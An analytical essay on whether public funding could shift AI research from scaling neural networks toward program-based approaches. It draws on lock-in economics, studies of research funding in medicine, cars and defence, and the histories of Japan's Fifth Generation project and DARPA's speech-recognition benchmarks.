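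In AI, the gap can widen much faster than in energy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making powerful AI safe, cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, networks become eight times as efficient in two years. If that counts as eight times as advanced, and programs make no progress in the meantime, a two-year delay multiplies the necessary subsidy by 16 at an elasticity of 3. This is a crude use of the model, but it suggests why studying the question for a few years first could be expensive.

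Acemoglu and colleagues also find that rich countries may be able to avert disaster by acting alone if clean and dirty inputs are good enough substitutes, because other countries copy their technology and so adopt the clean kind too. This is encouraging for a single government that wants to influence which approach to AI dominates, though models of races between rivals are less encouraging.

### What holds scaling in place

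Both models assume that a technology gains advantages from its past success. In AI, these advantages come through chips, software, trained staff and data, and some are harder to overcome than others.

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out how to train them by the 1980s, but the networks took off only around 2012, when they began to run on graphics chips designed for video games. Chipmakers now design hardware for them. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses spiking networks, which use much less energy and whose artificial neurons switch on only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed them as an alternative since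 the 1990s, but standard hardware runs them badly and they have never caught on.

Program search is also poorly suited to AI chips, which are fastest when they do the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers, because a search through possible programs keeps branching in different directions. It can still run on ordinary processors, which are plentiful, so the hardware lottery will do little harm to small program-based projects. But the lottery could matter a great deal if programs turn out to need as much computation as neural networks do.

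Fishman and Hancox-Li put more weight on software and skills. Engineers have spent years building TensorFlow and PyTorch, the standard toolkits for neural networks, which exist largely to automate the calculus behind training. Researchers have also developed an intuition for what makes neural networks work, and have published far more about them than about anything else in machine learning. The switching cost is the loss of these advantages. Researchers who move to another approach have fewer tools and fewer ideas to borrow, and are less likely to get a result that anyone notices.

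Fishman and Hancox-Li also have some evidence that popularity can make a design look better than it is. Transformers overtook an older type of neural network, the convolutional network, at recognising images. When researchers added some of the transformers' engineering improvements to convolutional networks, the older design became competitive again on large collections of images. So part of the transformers' advantage came from the effort put into them. Both designs are neural networks, however, so this is weak evidence about whether programs would catch up if they received the same attention. Fishman and Hancox-Li think the only way to find out is to invest a similar amount of effort in the alternatives, which no public funder can afford.

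The supply of trained people reinforces the current approach's lead. Shah and colleagues report that the AI courses on Coursera, an online teaching platform, had 6.8 million enrolments in 2023, and argue that this workforce is best placed to improve the current approach. Public funding can also reinforce that lead. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) argues that grant agencies favour established methods because they ask applicants for preliminary results and evidence of feasibility, which people using a new method often cannot supply. A funder that wants an alternative to scaling may have to change its selection rules as well as its budget.

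Data is probably the weakest of these ties. A program-writing system can learn from much of the same public text and code as a language model. But only companies with many users can see what those users ask for and where the answers fail.

Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to stay dominant for the foreseeable future, and their detailed argument covers the years to 2030. They think investors will have less incentive to fund alternatives while scaling keeps working, because unproven approaches are riskier and take longer to pay off, and because a change of paradigm could strand the data centres and staff that companies have already paid for. They also know of no alternative that comes close to matching the progress of neural networks. They acknowledge that investors will have more reason to look for something cheaper if scaling keeps getting more expensive, but they still expect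 the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of the money.

The fear of stranded assets should fade fastest. Puffert calls durable equipment the most trivial source of lock-in, because the lock-in lasts only until the equipment wears out, which takes about six years for Google's servers. But his history of railways shows why replacing equipment may not be enough to end lock-in. The most common distance between rails, four feet eight and a half inches, dates from horse-drawn coal carts. None of the original track survives, but railways have kept the width because they almost never replace all their track and trains at once, and every new piece has to fit the old ones. An AI company faces much the same constraint when it replaces its chips, because the new ones have to suit its existing software and staff.

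Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. Google DeepMind assumes that scaling will continue, so its safety plan focuses on methods that fit how it already trains models. This is sensible for a developer that thinks powerful AI could arrive by 2030. But if every developer reasons this way, even safety funding goes to the dominant approach. Arthur expected such beliefs to make lock-in worse, even when they rested on little evidence.

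Rising costs are the best reason to think that the market might change direction without intervention from funders or governments. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, switching to clean technology becomes easier if the dirty technology depends on a resource that is running out. A shortage of electricity or training data could similarly make it easier to switch away from scaling. But the cheaper alternative that investors turn to might just be a more efficient neural network.

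### How well programs can replace networks

The result in the pollution model depends mainly on how well one technology can replace the other. The same is true of AI, where how well one approach can replace another varies from task to task. An explicit program can replace a neural network in a job with an exact specification, such as checking a payment or controlling a valve. But no one knows how to write an explicit program that holds an open conversation as well as a language model does.

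If programs could do the general work of networks, funding could in principle help them replace networks entirely, and it could stop once programs had taken the lead. But researchers would also have the strongest reason to stay with the leader in this case, so the initial push would have to be enormous. If programs can replace networks only in a few jobs, a modest grant can create a protected niche by attracting researchers to work on programs for those jobs, but people will still use networks for everything else.

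A small push can have a large and lasting effect only if the two approaches are good substitutes and the gap between them is still small. Those conditions may hold for some narrow tasks, but they do not hold for general-purpose AI today, and they become less likely to hold every year that scaling advances faster than its rival.

Economists can estimate an elasticity for fuels from decades of prices and sales. Program-based AI has no such record, because hardly anyone sells a product that competes directly with a frontier model. A funder therefore has to guess the elasticity, which is the number that matters most. Small trials in which the same buyer compares both approaches on real tasks would be a cheap way to improve the guess.

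### When networks make programs cheap to write

So far the two technologies have competed and improved separately. But now that language models write and verify programs, progress on networks also makes programs cheaper to produce.

Suppose we change Arthur's first example so that each adoption of A also adds 0.05 to the value of B. With 100 adopters of A and none of B, the subsidy needed to persuade someone to choose B falls from 8 to 3 for people who prefer B, and from 12 to 7 for people who prefer A. If each adoption of A added the full 0.1 to B, people who prefer B would choose it without any subsidy. Once more than 20 of them had done so, people who prefer A would choose it too.

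That is too hopeful for AI, because a network still has to write each new program. In producing programs, the two technologies are more like complements, such as cars and tyres, than substitutes, such as coal and solar power. For complements, the pollution model predicts that researchers will move towards whichever part is holding back the rest, even without a subsidy. An obvious place for them to go would be specifications, which Tolmach and Klaus call the new bottleneck.

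Funders are therefore more likely to make a difference by paying for things that better networks do not automatically supply, such as methods for finding out what people want a program to do or accurate models of the machines it will control, than by paying for more AI-written code or proofs. This would help bring about a hybrid outcome, but it would not draw researchers away from scaling. Shah and colleagues count tool use and AI agents as part of the current paradigm, so by their definition the hybrid would not displace that paradigm.

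Scaling could still become less dominant in everyday use. Once a network has written a reliable program for a job, the program can run millions of times without the network. A developer that charges for each use of its model then loses most of its income from that job, while the customer saves money and gets a program that people can check. So customers are more likely than frontier developers to push for replacing networks with the programs those networks write.

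## Statistical studies of whether money changes the direction of research

The economic models assume that researchers follow money, but they don't show how much it takes to redirect them. Economists have tried to measure this in medicine, cars and defence, where the records go back decades. It is hard to know what researchers would have studied without the money, because funders tend to back topics that already look promising. The more convincing studies therefore use funding that arrived for reasons unrelated to the topic's promise, such as a war or a lucky draw.

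### The price of moving a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also publishes requests for applications, which set money aside for topics it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these requests to estimate what it takes to get a scientist to change topics.

Myers paired the requests with about 140,000 scientists who could have applied, which gave 20 million combinations. For each pair, software scored how closely the request matched the scientist's earlier publications, giving extra weight to rare topics. He then estimated how the chance of applying depended on the match, the money on offer and the expected number of rivals.

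The average chance was about 5 in 10,000. In one version of the calculation, increasing the money on offer by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread) raised the chance by about 4 in 10,000. Making the match closer by one standard deviation raised it by about 17 in 10,000.

Comparing the two effects implies that the NIH would have to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist one standard deviation further from their past work. The increase is "in expectation", meaning it accounts for the chance of winning as well as the size of the award. These figures come from the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), and the published article's appendix repeats the fourfold increase.

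One standard deviation is not very far, and projects that distance apart can look much the same to an outsider. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine on the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would be a trial of a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys.

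The $1 million figure may overstate the cost of redirecting AI researchers. Biomedical scientists often need equipment that costs more than $100,000 apiece, whereas someone who moves to program synthesis mostly needs new skills. NIH staff also told Myers that they use requests for applications to fill gaps in what the agency funds. If scientists had avoided those topics for reasons other than unfamiliarity, part of the $1 million compensates them for doing work they find unattractive.

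Money mostly attracts people who are already close to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. For a funder of program-based AI, the top 1% would be people who already work on programming languages, proof tools or program synthesis. They are the cheapest to recruit, but funding them probably adds the least research that would not have happened anyway.

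It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Citing a draft of Myers's study, Dinerstein (2019) reports in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* that many researchers went back to their main interests when the award ended. This account is second-hand, but it matches the pollution model's prediction for a subsidy that ends before the lagging technology has overtaken the leading one.

Myers did find that targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Funders can also change the length of a grant as well as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on researchers without a permanent job.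 A five-year grant may therefore do little to encourage a young researcher to pursue an unfashionable approach if they will need to find a job when it ends.

### Fuel prices and clean cars

A government can also influence research indirectly, by changing what companies can sell. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested this on the car industry in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*. They sorted several decades of patents from 80 countries into clean technologies, such as electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and dirty ones based on the combustion engine. When companies faced higher fuel prices, including tax, they patented more clean technology and less dirty technology.

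The study by Aghion and colleagues is closer to the question about AI than the NIH study is, because it concerns two rival technologies that do the same job, and private companies paid for the research. Aghion and colleagues also found that a company's choice between clean and dirty innovation depended on its own earlier patents and on what other inventors around it had been doing, which supports the most important assumption in the theory of directed technical change.

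If AI companies behave in the same way, frontier developers will respond less to a given incentive than a newcomer would, because nearly all of their experience is with neural networks. But the same tendency would favor programs once a company had built up some experience with them. Aghion and colleagues also simulated how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty technology, so they thought a large enough price change could cause the switch.

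AI has no obvious equivalent of a fuel price. A carbon tax works because every litre of petrol does a known amount of damage, and drivers notice the price when they choose a car. Nobody can yet measure how much risk a neural network adds each time someone uses it. A tax on computing power would be easy to collect, but it would encourage companies to make their networks more efficient, just as a fuel tax encourages more efficient petrol engines.

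### Whether grants add research or replace it

Even if public money reaches the right topic, companies might respond by cutting their own spending on it. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public funding makes private research more worthwhile, for example by paying for a laboratory that companies can also use.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the way the NIH awards grants to test for crowding out in medicine. Reviewers score every application, and each NIH institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are similar in quality, so which of them get funded is close to random.

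Suppose ten applications for research on one type of cancer land near the cut-off. On average, five should succeed. If seven do, the area receives two more grants than expected, worth about $3.2 million at the average grant size of $1.6 million. The researchers calculated this windfall for about 14,000 combinations of disease, scientific method and year between 1980 and 2005, and checked whether areas with larger windfalls later had more private patents. They counted patents that drew on similar research, whether or not those patents cited NIH-funded work.

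An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents. If public money had completely crowded out private research, the figure would have been about zero. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to about 5.3. A simpler comparison, which uses all the changes in an area's funding rather than only those due to luck, gives a much more precise estimate of 3.6 patents, but it is more likely to mislead if the NIH favours areas where progress is about to speed up. Neither result rules out partial crowding out, because companies could have spent less and still patented more if public research had made their own work more productive.

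Two other results in the study matter for changing the direction of research. Valuable patents were rare, as it took about $130 million of funding to produce one extra patent on a drug that had reached the last stage of trials or beyond. And at least as many of the extra patents were for other diseases as for the disease that the NIH grant was meant to address.

This is good news for medicine but a concern for a funder who wants programs to gain on neural networks. A better proof checker, for instance, lets developers automatically grade a network's answers during training. If research on programs helps both approaches equally, the gap between them stays the same.

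Such side benefits are also hard to trace. The US Department of Energy gives small companies research grants of $150,000 to $1 million, often for inventions it has specified in advance. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D*, found that tracing only the citations between patents and papers would miss about half of the benefits these grants brought to other inventors. An evaluation of a programme such as ARIA's could similarly underestimate its benefits if it counted only the work citing it.

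### Defence money and private research

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, looked directly at company spending in 26 industries over 23 years in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. To find public money that did not depend on an industry's prospects, they used national defence budgets, which rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks. When an American president increases spending on defence research, aerospace companies receive far more of the money than textile companies, whatever is happening in either industry.

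When public research funding in an industry rose by 10%, private companies raised their own research spending by about 5% the following year. For the average industry, this meant an extra $6 of private money for each public dollar. The effect was smaller among about 12,600 French companies, where a 10% rise in a company's subsidies led it to spend 1.2% more of its own money on research, or about €0.85 for each public euro. The industry figure may be higher because companies that receive no grant also learn from, or try to keep up with, those that do.

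Moretti and colleagues tested whether companies might spend more on research because they expect a war to bring orders for new aircraft, rather than because of the research money. They looked at the parts of defence budgets that do not pay for research, such as soldiers' wages and ordinary equipment. Those should also rise when companies expect more orders, but they had no detectable effect on private research. Moretti and colleagues could not completely rule out this explanation, and they warn that their results do not show that defence spending is the best way to encourage innovation.

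Crowding out is most likely when the number of people who can do the work is fixed, because a grant then only bids up their pay. In the OECD data, more public money came with more research jobs and a smaller rise in pay, which suggests that industries could find more people to hire. AI may be different for now, given how much the frontier developers pay.

These studies mainly measure how much research companies do rather than what kind. A defence grant might lead an aerospace company to do more of the same research. In AI, a general increase in public research funding could therefore attract private money and still strengthen scaling, because companies see the best return there.

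### How AI research narrowed

Nobody has run an experiment like the NIH's on approaches to AI. The closest evidence describes what researchers worked on as companies invested heavily in the field. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) analysed papers on arXiv, the preprint server where most AI researchers post their work. Their data end in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

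Software sorted the words in the papers' abstracts into more than 550 topics. The researchers then measured diversity in three ways. The simplest is based on how evenly papers are spread across topics, and one version adds up the squares of the topics' shares. With ten equal topics, the sum is 0.1. If one topic grows to 91% and the other nine shrink to 1% each, the sum rises to 0.83, which means much less diversity. The second measure is based on how different the topics are from each other, regardless of how many papers each has. The third combines the first two.

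Diversity rose strongly after 2012 by the first and third measures, as researchers applied neural networks to new problems, and stopped rising in 2017. The second measure levelled off earlier in most versions. So the "narrowing" in the title mainly meant that diversity stopped rising, though some versions showed signs of a decline. Topics associated with symbolic methods did lose share.

A topic's share of a growing field can fall while its number of papers rises. Sixty per cent of the AI papers in the data appeared after 2018. If a field grows tenfold while a topic falls from 10% of it to 5%, the topic has five times as many papers as before. For a funder who only wants research on an alternative to continue, the number of active researchers matters more than their share, but these measures mostly track shares.

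Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than other institutions. They concentrated on language, images, recommendation systems and the computing hardware behind neural networks, and did less work on symbolic methods, health and ethics. In random samples of 1,000 papers, company research was less diverse by every measure. The result was weaker when Klinger and colleagues compared 188 individual organisations and adjusted for how much each one published. Companies were narrower in 15 of 18 versions of that calculation, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five.

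Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley had some of the least diverse research in the data, as did Google and Microsoft. The four universities also wrote many papers with companies. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company author received about twice as many citations as other papers, even after allowing for topic and year. They say they have not shown that companies pulled these universities towards neural networks. The universities and companies may each have noticed that neural networks were working. Other institutions may also have had more diverse research partly because some of their academics lacked the skills or computers to use the newest methods.

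They also think research grants are unlikely to have much effect unless governments give companies a reason to change. One such reason would be penalties for failures of AI systems, the closest equivalent to a fuel tax. They point out that public budgets are small and that officials have their own reasons to back whatever seems most likely to help their country's industry. An official who does want to support a neglected approach has to judge it with less information than the applicants have.

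### Applying the estimates to AI

The table shows what ARIA's average of $22 million a year would buy if AI researchers and companies responded to funding exactly as those in the other fields did.

| Study | Main estimate | What $22 million a year would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Myers | $1 million a year moves one scientist one standard deviation | 22 scientists moved a short distance |
| Azoulay and colleagues, all private patents | 2.7 for every $10 million | About 6 a year |
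| Azoulay and colleagues, patents on advanced drugs | 0.08 for every $10 million | About 1 every six years |
| Moretti and colleagues, French companies | €0.85 of private research for every €1 | $19 million of private research |
| Moretti and colleagues, OECD industries | $6 of private research for every $1 | $132 million of private research |

Even the highest estimate, $132 million, is less than 1.5% of what Anthropic alone was spending on research computing in early 2026. That amount would matter a great deal to a small field, but it would be a negligible share of total spending.

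The estimates also come from fields where the government is a major funder. In 2008 the NIH funded 28% of American medical research and pharmaceutical companies funded 37%, so a drug company could hardly ignore the NIH as easily as an AI company could ignore ARIA.

In the defence study, a 5% rise in private research is worth $6 per public dollar only because companies in the average industry spend around twelve times as much on research as the government gives them. In American aerospace, where company and government spending were much closer, the same percentage implies only about $0.64. If it held in AI, where Anthropic's spending on research computing is 400 times ARIA's yearly spending, each public dollar would attract about $200. That is absurd, so the percentage cannot hold when the public share is so small.

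Another problem is that Myers estimated only the cost of a small move, from one monkey vaccine to another. Moving from training neural networks to writing formal specifications is surely a change several times as large. If each step of the size Myers studied multiplied the required funding by four, two steps would take 16 times the original funding and three steps 64 times. The real increase could be smaller, but grants of an ordinary size probably would not convert many established neural network researchers.

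Public research also takes a long time to reach industry. Within ten years, only 20% of NIH grants from the early 1980s had produced work that a patent cited, and under 40% of grants from the early 1990s had. The transformer design was first published in 2017, less than ten years before the latest frontier models.

The findings about people are probably the most useful for AI. Scientists who already have a body of work, equipment and a reputation in one subject give up a lot by switching. A new doctoral student has none of these, so fellowships for students should be a cheaper way to build up a field than grants to get established scientists to switch.

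## Three historical cases of funders backing an approach to computing

The studies of medicine, cars and defence measure small changes in what people work on. Funders have seldom tried to change how a whole field builds its systems, so evidence about that has to come from historical cases. Japan's government tried in 1982 by choosing a design. In the late 1980s DARPA changed how it measured success, and the field moved to a new approach the agency had not picked in advance. In 2004 a Canadian institute began supporting a few researchers who still believed in neural networks when most of their colleagues had lost interest.

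### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982 and ran it through a new laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT). ICOT's *Aim of the Project* explains that the planners made logic programming the basis of the whole system because they expected future computers to work mainly by reasoning from stored knowledge. The project is the closest any government project has come to what some supporters of program-based AI now want.

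In logic programming, people write facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If a user asks for Carla's grandparent, the computer finds that Bob is Carla's parent and that Ann is Bob's, and answers "Ann". Each step is a logical inference, and ICOT measured the speed of its machines in inferences per second. Anyone can read the rules and see how the computer reached its answer.

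A harder question can branch into an enormous number of possible proofs, so ICOT developed the parallel inference machine, which divided the search among hundreds of processors. The IPSJ Computer Museum reports that the project produced five models, including one with 512 processors and one with 256. They ran programs in ICOT's own language, KL1, and even the operating system was mostly a KL1 program of about 133,000 lines.

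The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). That is $38 million a year over eleven years, less than twice ARIA's yearly average for Safeguarded AI, though the gap is wider after adjusting for inflation. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) reports that in 1991 ICOT had a budget of ¥7.2 billion and 90 researchers, and that another 500 people worked on the project at other companies.

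Much of the technology worked. A parallel machine has to assign work to its processors during a search, because nobody can predict which branches will grow. ICOT's theorem prover did this so well that its speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, and it later proved some open problems in algebra. The German logic researcher Wolfgang Bibel reported that the project also met its target of 100 million inferences per second (Bibel, 1992, in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*).

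### Why ordinary computers overtook the inference machines

After the main project ended, ICOT wrote software that translated KL1 programs into C, a language that almost any computer can run. Uchida reports that the first version, released in November 1993, made 3.7 million inferences per second on a commercial computer from the American company DEC. At that speed, about 27 such computers could have matched the project's target of 100 million inferences per second, provided they could share the work perfectly.

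Bibel pointed out in 1992 that a specialised machine takes years to design, and that general-purpose machines may improve enough in that time to make up for not being specialised. He still expected machines built for logic to win in the end. The American computer scientist Evan Tick wrote in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that one could criticise ICOT for naively trying to leapfrog conventional microprocessors, which got faster every year. Japanese companies had no experience of designing microprocessors when the project began.

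ICOT, which relied on one ministry to fund its inference machines, was also competing with a far richer industry, whose millions of customers paid for improvements to ordinary computers. Akarinohon's *Fifth Generation Computer*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, puts the project's yearly spending at under 1% of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development. This is a weak source, but the industry would still have far outspent the project even if the true share were several times higher.

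Specialised hardware for neural networks had the same trouble, so the choice of logic doesn't explain this failure. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes how DARPA and companies such as Intel developed neural-network chips in the late 1980s and early 1990s, which ordinary digital chips soon overtook. Neural-network researchers had to wait for graphics chips, which video-game buyers paid for. The programs a funder backs are more likely to be competitive if they run on hardware that others are already improving.

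The inference machines also kept ICOT's software from spreading. Nearly all of its major programs ran only on those machines, so when MITI made the programs free in 1992, hardly anyone outside the project could use them properly. A laboratory that wanted the theorem prover also had to adopt the language, the operating system and the hardware, which made switching harder for the people ICOT needed to win over. By late 1994, as versions for ordinary computers were appearing, more than 2,100 people had copied ICOT's software.

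### How people judged the project

ICOT held an evaluation workshop in June 1992. In a preface published by ICOT, the organisers wrote that they had invited overseas researchers who had collaborated with the project, so the judges were hardly independent. One of them, Ehud Shapiro, described the event as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials in the room, because speaker after speaker, himself included, urged them to keep ICOT open (Shapiro 1992). Since the judges were friendly to the project, the most useful parts of their reports are the concessions.

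Shapiro thought ICOT had shown that logic programming was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. He thought this was partly because ICOT lacked time, but mainly because it had developed its applications in-house rather than leaving them to people who needed them. He proposed about 50 grants of ¥10 million a year for outside groups who wanted to use the software. That would have cost ¥500 million a year, or 7% of ICOT's 1991 budget.

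Bibel called the project an outstanding scientific success but admitted that its economic impact was "probably close to zero". He acknowledged that he might be biased, since he had shared its vision from the start. Tick thought the project's best result was the people it trained, which most observers had missed. Companies lent young engineers to ICOT, where they worked with foreign scientists and engineers from rival companies, and an unusually large number earned doctorates. Uchida counted about 30 researchers who moved from the project to major universities between 1991 and 1993.

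A high-level committee that MITI set up reached a similar verdict. It thought highly of the research but judged the results too far from market needs for companies to sell them within a few years.

Later studies in Japan were more favorable than the press coverage had been. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics were wrong to judge the project by whether it made Japanese industry more competitive, because the government's aim was to fund basic research that would benefit the world. They conclude that the project achieved this aim, and add that the research it started continued without government money, which is unusual. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, agree that the project spread knowledge well, but doubt that it should be a model for others.

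This is a fair defence against the charge that ICOT produced nothing to sell, but it doesn't help much with the question of whether funders can change the dominant approach. Shapiro's 1982 report had described the project's ultimate goal as integrated hardware and software for the major computer applications of the next decade. When he reread it, he thought ICOT had built such a system, but the world's major applications did not run on it. The project's staff, including people at other companies, fell from 590 in 1991 to 90 in 1993. Of the five outcomes a funder might achieve, the project came closest to keeping an alternative alive.

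Bibel proposed judging the project by its net effect, which amounts to comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Without ICOT, fewer people would have learned logic programming, and perhaps nobody would have tested it on such large parallel machines. Ordinary computers would surely have improved just as fast.

The Fifth Generation project's largest effect may have been on other governments. Garvey recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation* how American experts portrayed the project as an economic threat, which persuaded governments across the developed world to fund their own AI projects. Koch and Peterson (2024) write in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that it spurred DARPA to invest $1 billion in advanced computing. That is more than twice what Japan spent. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*,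 thought the main effect in Europe was on how governments organised research, since companies and universities there had previously had little contact. A national programme that alarms other countries can therefore lead them to spend far more than its own budget, but it cannot control what they spend the money on.

### How a shared test changed speech research

DARPA had been the main American funder of AI since the early 1960s, and for a long time it asked for little in return. Koch and Peterson cite an official history in which programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge a project, so they watched how nervous the speakers were and how other grant holders reacted. By the late 1980s this had stopped working. Companies had oversold expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules people had written by hand, and funding for AI collapsed.

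Speech recognition had an even worse reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a respected executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. When a DARPA programme manager named Allen Sears wanted to fund it again in 1985, he had only a small budget and needed a way to show quickly what the money had bought. Koch and Peterson describe his solution, which people now call benchmarking. It worked like this:

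1. DARPA chose a narrow task, such as turning recorded speech into text, and gave every team the same data.
2. The teams built their systems however they liked, and then ran them on recordings the systems had never processed before.
3. A neutral agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, scored the results.
4. The best score won the grant, but every team had to reveal its methods.

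If someone says "how many ships are in port" and the system writes "how many chips are in port", it gets five of the six words right and scores 83%. The score doesn't reflect that the wrong word ruins the sentence, or how well the designers understand language. But it let DARPA compare systems that had nothing else in common.

Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a chain of unseen states, each likely to produce certain sounds. To everyone's surprise, the statistical system won by a small margin, and it won easily the following year, when five more teams joined.

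### Why the statistical method gained from shared data

The clearest account of the method comes from Frederick Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM from 1972. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) he describes recognition as a guess about which words someone said, given the sounds that the microphone picked up. The system looks for the words *W* that make this product as large as possible, where *A* is the sound:

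P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

P(*A* | *W*) is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and P(*W*) is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. Suppose the system has recognised "how many" and has to choose the next word. With some made-up numbers:

- "ships": 0.02 × 0.002 = 0.00004
- "chips": 0.03 × 0.0001 = 0.000003

The sound fits "chips" slightly better, but people in this setting ask about ships twenty times as often, so the system correctly writes "ships". IBM estimated the second probability by counting how often each word followed the two words before it in a large collection of text. If "how many ships" never appeared in the collection, its count would be zero and the system could never write it. IBM therefore blended in the frequencies of word pairs and single words.

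Both probabilities come from data, so more recordings and text improve the system without anyone having a new idea about language. A linguist who writes a new rule, by contrast, may fix one kind of mistake and cause another. DARPA's shared data therefore helped the statistical teams more than their rivals, even though the agency treated every team the same. The teams also had to reveal their methods, so a good technique could spread to every competitor by the next contest.

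Money was scarce, so researchers put up with this. The linguist Mark Liberman told Koch and Peterson that one researcher complained it was like being back in first grade. Church and Hestness think no other kind of programme could have found funding in America at the time (*A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, 2019). The Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 to supply the field with shared data (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*). Benchmarks spread to translation, document search and computer vision, and eventually a record score became almost a requirement for publishing at the main machine-learning conferences.

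### Whether statistics would have won anyway

Liberman (2018) argues in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* that these common tasks, and the research communities that grew up around them, played a critical part in AI's move from hand-written rules to learning from data. But he belongs to the consortium that supplies the data, and it is possible that statistical methods were already winning and the contests only made this obvious.

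Jelinek's history indicates that IBM had paid for much of the progress in speech recognition before DARPA held its first contest. IBM began its work on speech in 1972 because it worried that customers would run out of uses for more powerful computers. By 1984 it had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary that transcribed speech in roughly real time, provided the speaker paused between words. The team taught its methods in Italy in 1980, at MIT in 1983 and in Austria in 1986.

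Jelinek's team was "sure" that a proper grammatical model would beat counting three-word sequences, but adding parts of speech did not help. Faster computers and larger collections of text were also making statistical methods stronger every year, regardless of what DARPA did.

Yet the rest of the field had not followed IBM by 1987. Good results alone had also failed to settle the matter in the 1970s. In 1971 DARPA set a five-year target for speech systems of a 1,000-word vocabulary and errors of meaning in fewer than 10% of cases. A system called Harpy beat the target, but informed people could still disagree about what had made it work. Alspector and Dietterich say that Harpy had adopted the statistical approach of an earlier system, Dragon, whereas Jelinek groups it with the systems that relied on templates and hand-written rules. DARPA did not renew its support, and most researchers did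 not switch to statistics.

Ordinary peer review was slow to recognise the new methods too. In 1988 Jelinek's team submitted its first results on statistical translation to a major conference, and an anonymous reviewer replied that "the crude force of computers is not science". But a leading journal published the translation work in 1990, two years after the rejection, so the resistance was already weakening. IBM also needed the government's help to collect text. In 1987 Jelinek asked DARPA to organise a large public collection, because the owners of the text would have charged a company as rich as IBM too much. His request led to the Linguistic Data Consortium.

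Koch and Peterson can't settle this. They interviewed 45 people, including DARPA managers who had introduced the contests and might be inclined to credit them. Their analysis of 90,000 papers starts in 1993, six years after the first contest, so it can't show whether statistical research sped up when the contests began. Most likely, statistics would have won eventually and DARPA made it happen several years sooner, which would still be a remarkable return on a small budget.

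### What the same tests did later

Benchmarks did not immediately reduce the field to one method. Throughout the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks competed with several other kinds of statistical model, and each was popular for a time. The first editor of the field's main journal asked authors for theory as well as scores. Many papers also plotted how accuracy improved with the number of training examples, so methods that needed little data got credit for it.

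The balance changed in 2012 with ImageNet, a contest in which systems identified objects in photographs. A neural network called AlexNet beat every other method by more than ten percentage points. Koch and Peterson note that its design was almost the same as a 1989 network's, but it ran on graphics chips, so its makers could give it 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. After that, publications on neural networks grew rapidly, while research on the other methods stayed roughly flat.

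Once larger networks reliably scored higher, a test of accuracy alone favoured whoever had the most data and computing power. It also made researchers more cautious, because the safest way to set a record was to make a small improvement to the current best system. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, another version of Koch and Peterson's study, adds that large networks are so hard to understand that researchers have few ways to judge them besides accuracy. So a measure that DARPA introduced in 1985 to get value for money helped scaling to dominate almost thirty years later.

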